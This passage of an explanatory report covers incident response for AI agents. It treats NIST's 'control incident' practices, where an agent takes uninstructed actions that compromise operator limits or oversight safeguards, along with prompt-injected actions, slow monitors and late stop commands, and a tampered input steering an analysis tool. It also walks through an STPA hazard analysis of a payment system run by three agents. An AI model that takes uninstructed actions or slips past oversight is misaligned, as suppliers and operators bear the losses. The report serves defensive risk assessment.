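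The Medicare portal and AISI's July tests showed that an agent can affect organisations with no connection to its owner. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which contains ten voluntary practices that address such cases. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

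The practices introduce the term "control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines this as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on its task or the safeguards for human oversight. A near miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The article calls the practices the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks of agents, but this claim overlooks guidance that two of the same agencies helped write in May.

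Actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed, so they are not control incidents in themselves. This distinction helps an investigator decide whether to look for an attacker or a fault in the agent's behaviour, but the harm to a supplier who loses money is the same either way. An assessor should therefore rate the harm to outsiders before sorting the causes.

In an opinion piece of 3 December, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". According to a Russian summary, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), the reporting stage does include notifying all affected parties, informing authorities as required and making information public where appropriate. But the practices are voluntary and mainly intended for organisations that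 train or evaluate agents. Victims also depend on the operator to discover what its agent did, as the Medicare breach showed, so Parnes's concern is reasonable.

Even the operator may struggle to find out what happened. In another scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, several agents together wrongly approve a payment or update a record. At the payment company, the retrieval agent's log might show that an order matched, the execution agent's log that it paid as instructed, and the planning agent's log that the task was complete. Someone would have to combine all three logs to find the mistake, and the version of the order from that day may no longer exist.

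NIST heard similar concerns from incident responders. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants said incidents are difficult to reproduce and that isolating one computer may not contain an agent with access to several services. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that an organisation may shut down far more than it needs to if it can't tell how far an incident has spread.

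The payment company can prepare by giving each invoice one reference number that appears in every agent's log. It should also save the context, model version and tool results behind each payment, because running the agents again may produce a different result. The agencies recommend a unified audit log of all exchanges between agents. But Justin Webb, a lawyer at Snap, said in a webinar reported by White that companies have to consider whether an opponent could obtain such records in a lawsuit.

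Before anything goes wrong, the company also has to agree with its suppliers on who is responsible for what. Participants in NIST's workshop wanted stronger contract terms on vendors' duties and on who must report an incident. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its incident-response guide, possibly with a separate part on harm from misuse or malfunction. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an op-ed in Eurasia Review, proposes a standard record of near misses that other organisations could compare. Each record would list the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. The register should also name a contact for outsiders, because a supplier may notice a wrong payment before the company does.

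### Looking for unsafe control instead of broken parts

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that arise from how parts of a system control each other. It comes from an accident model by the safety engineer Leveson, and engineers use it in aviation and other high-hazard industries. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend STPA and its security version, STPA-Sec, for agents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop works properly. STPA therefore suits the scenario of the planning, retrieval and execution agents, where no single bug explains the whole failure.

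*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out four stages. The assessor first defines the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. In the company's version of the scenario, one loss is money paid to the wrong account, and the hazard is that the execution agent acts on unchecked information. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the execution agent must not act on unchecked information.

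The second stage is to draw a diagram of who controls what. The duty manager starts and stops the system, the planning agent assigns tasks to the other two, and the execution agent calls the payment tool. Arrows point down for these commands and up for feedback, such as search results, error messages and alerts.

At the third stage, the assessor considers how each command could be unsafe. It might be missing, harmful in itself, badly timed or of the wrong duration.

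| Command | Missing | Harmful | Badly timed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent assigns a task | It never requests a check of the order | The task is ambiguous | It requests payment before the check finishes | It keeps reassigning a task that has failed |
| Execution agent calls a tool | It skips the payee check | It picks an unapproved tool | It pays before the payee check returns | It keeps using a tool that returns instructions |
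| Duty manager stops the agents | Nobody stops them while false results spread | The stop interrupts a batch and leaves payments unrecorded | The stop comes after the money has left | The agents restart before anyone removes the false results |

The last stage is to explain how each unsafe command could arise. Suppose the search tool is overloaded and returns an empty list. The planning agent cannot tell this from a search that found no order, so it follows its instructions and tries again, which adds to the overload. This can happen even when no component is broken. The remedy is to make the search tool return a separate message when it fails, and to stop the planning agent after two retries. Reviewers who examine each agent alone could easily miss both changes.

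The duty manager's stop command can fail because it comes too late. When Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to their coding agent, they also found that the command to stop an agent may come after the damage, because the alert was late or approval was slow. They cite a 30-minute monitoring delay from material published by AI developers. If the payment company's alerts took that long and the duty manager needed another ten minutes, the agents would run for 40 minutes after going wrong. The company's ten-minute limit therefore has to include the time the alert takes.

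STPA will not find harm to outsiders unless somebody lists it as a loss. Carlucci and colleagues define losses from the developer's perspective to keep their analysis manageable. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) proposes having indirect stakeholders committed to the public interest help map the system, and using their input in the full STPA. The payment company could start by asking two of its smaller suppliers what a late or wrong payment would do to them.

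### Whether STPA is worth the effort

Carlucci and colleagues found that STPA needed little adaptation for an AI agent and identified plausible hazards that tests of the model alone would miss. However, they worked from public documents, and a language model suggested many of the possible causes. They acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They declined to rank the hazards because the study doesn't show how many are real. An organisation would need its own data to decide which to treat first.

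*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with two older methods by having 21 students at the University of Stuttgart analyse safety-critical software. STPA was more effective than fault trees, which resemble attack trees, and than a method that lists how each component can fail, but it took the most time. The result is only suggestive because the participants were students and the software was not an AI agent.

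The common objection to STPA is that it takes too much work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a system with only five components and 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe commands and 320 loss scenarios. At ten minutes per scenario, an assessor would need more than 53 hours.

Mylius replies that an organisation can apply the method in stages, starting with the worst losses. He cites a pilot on the reliability of Google's services, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement relies on hindsight, and a small business could not spare two engineers for that long. But the table above has only three commands and 12 unsafe variants. At the same ratio, these would lead to 48 scenarios and take about eight hours, which is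 reasonable for a system that pays suppliers.

A language model can do part of the listing. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found language models effective at working systematically through a checklist of unsafe commands, for people to review. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool and found new hazards, including a tampered system description that steers the analysis. An assessor who uses a model this way should therefore draw the control diagram by hand and write at least a few scenarios before reading the model's list.

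### What is known about assessment practice

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed the literature on how organisations monitor AI systems. The resulting report, NIST (2026), records repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring systems after deployment. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities, standards bodies and civil society joined the later workshop on incidents.

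Comments from the participants in this work and from the companies that gave feedback on IMDA's framework indicate which gaps practitioners notice. Neither source is a survey of assessment practice, so they cannot show what share of organisations test their agents together or repeat an assessment after a model update. The participants also volunteered, so they are probably more interested in the subject than most organisations that run agents. The industry surveys that *ThreatForest* cites are more relevant to how common these practices are, but they concern threat modelling in general.

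A useful survey would name its sponsor and sample organisations that run agents. It would also ask for dates and records, because almost any company can truthfully say that it "assesses AI risk". The payment company could check its own register in an afternoon by listing when each agent was last assessed and when its model, tools or permissions last changed. It would then reassess every agent that had changed since its last assessment.
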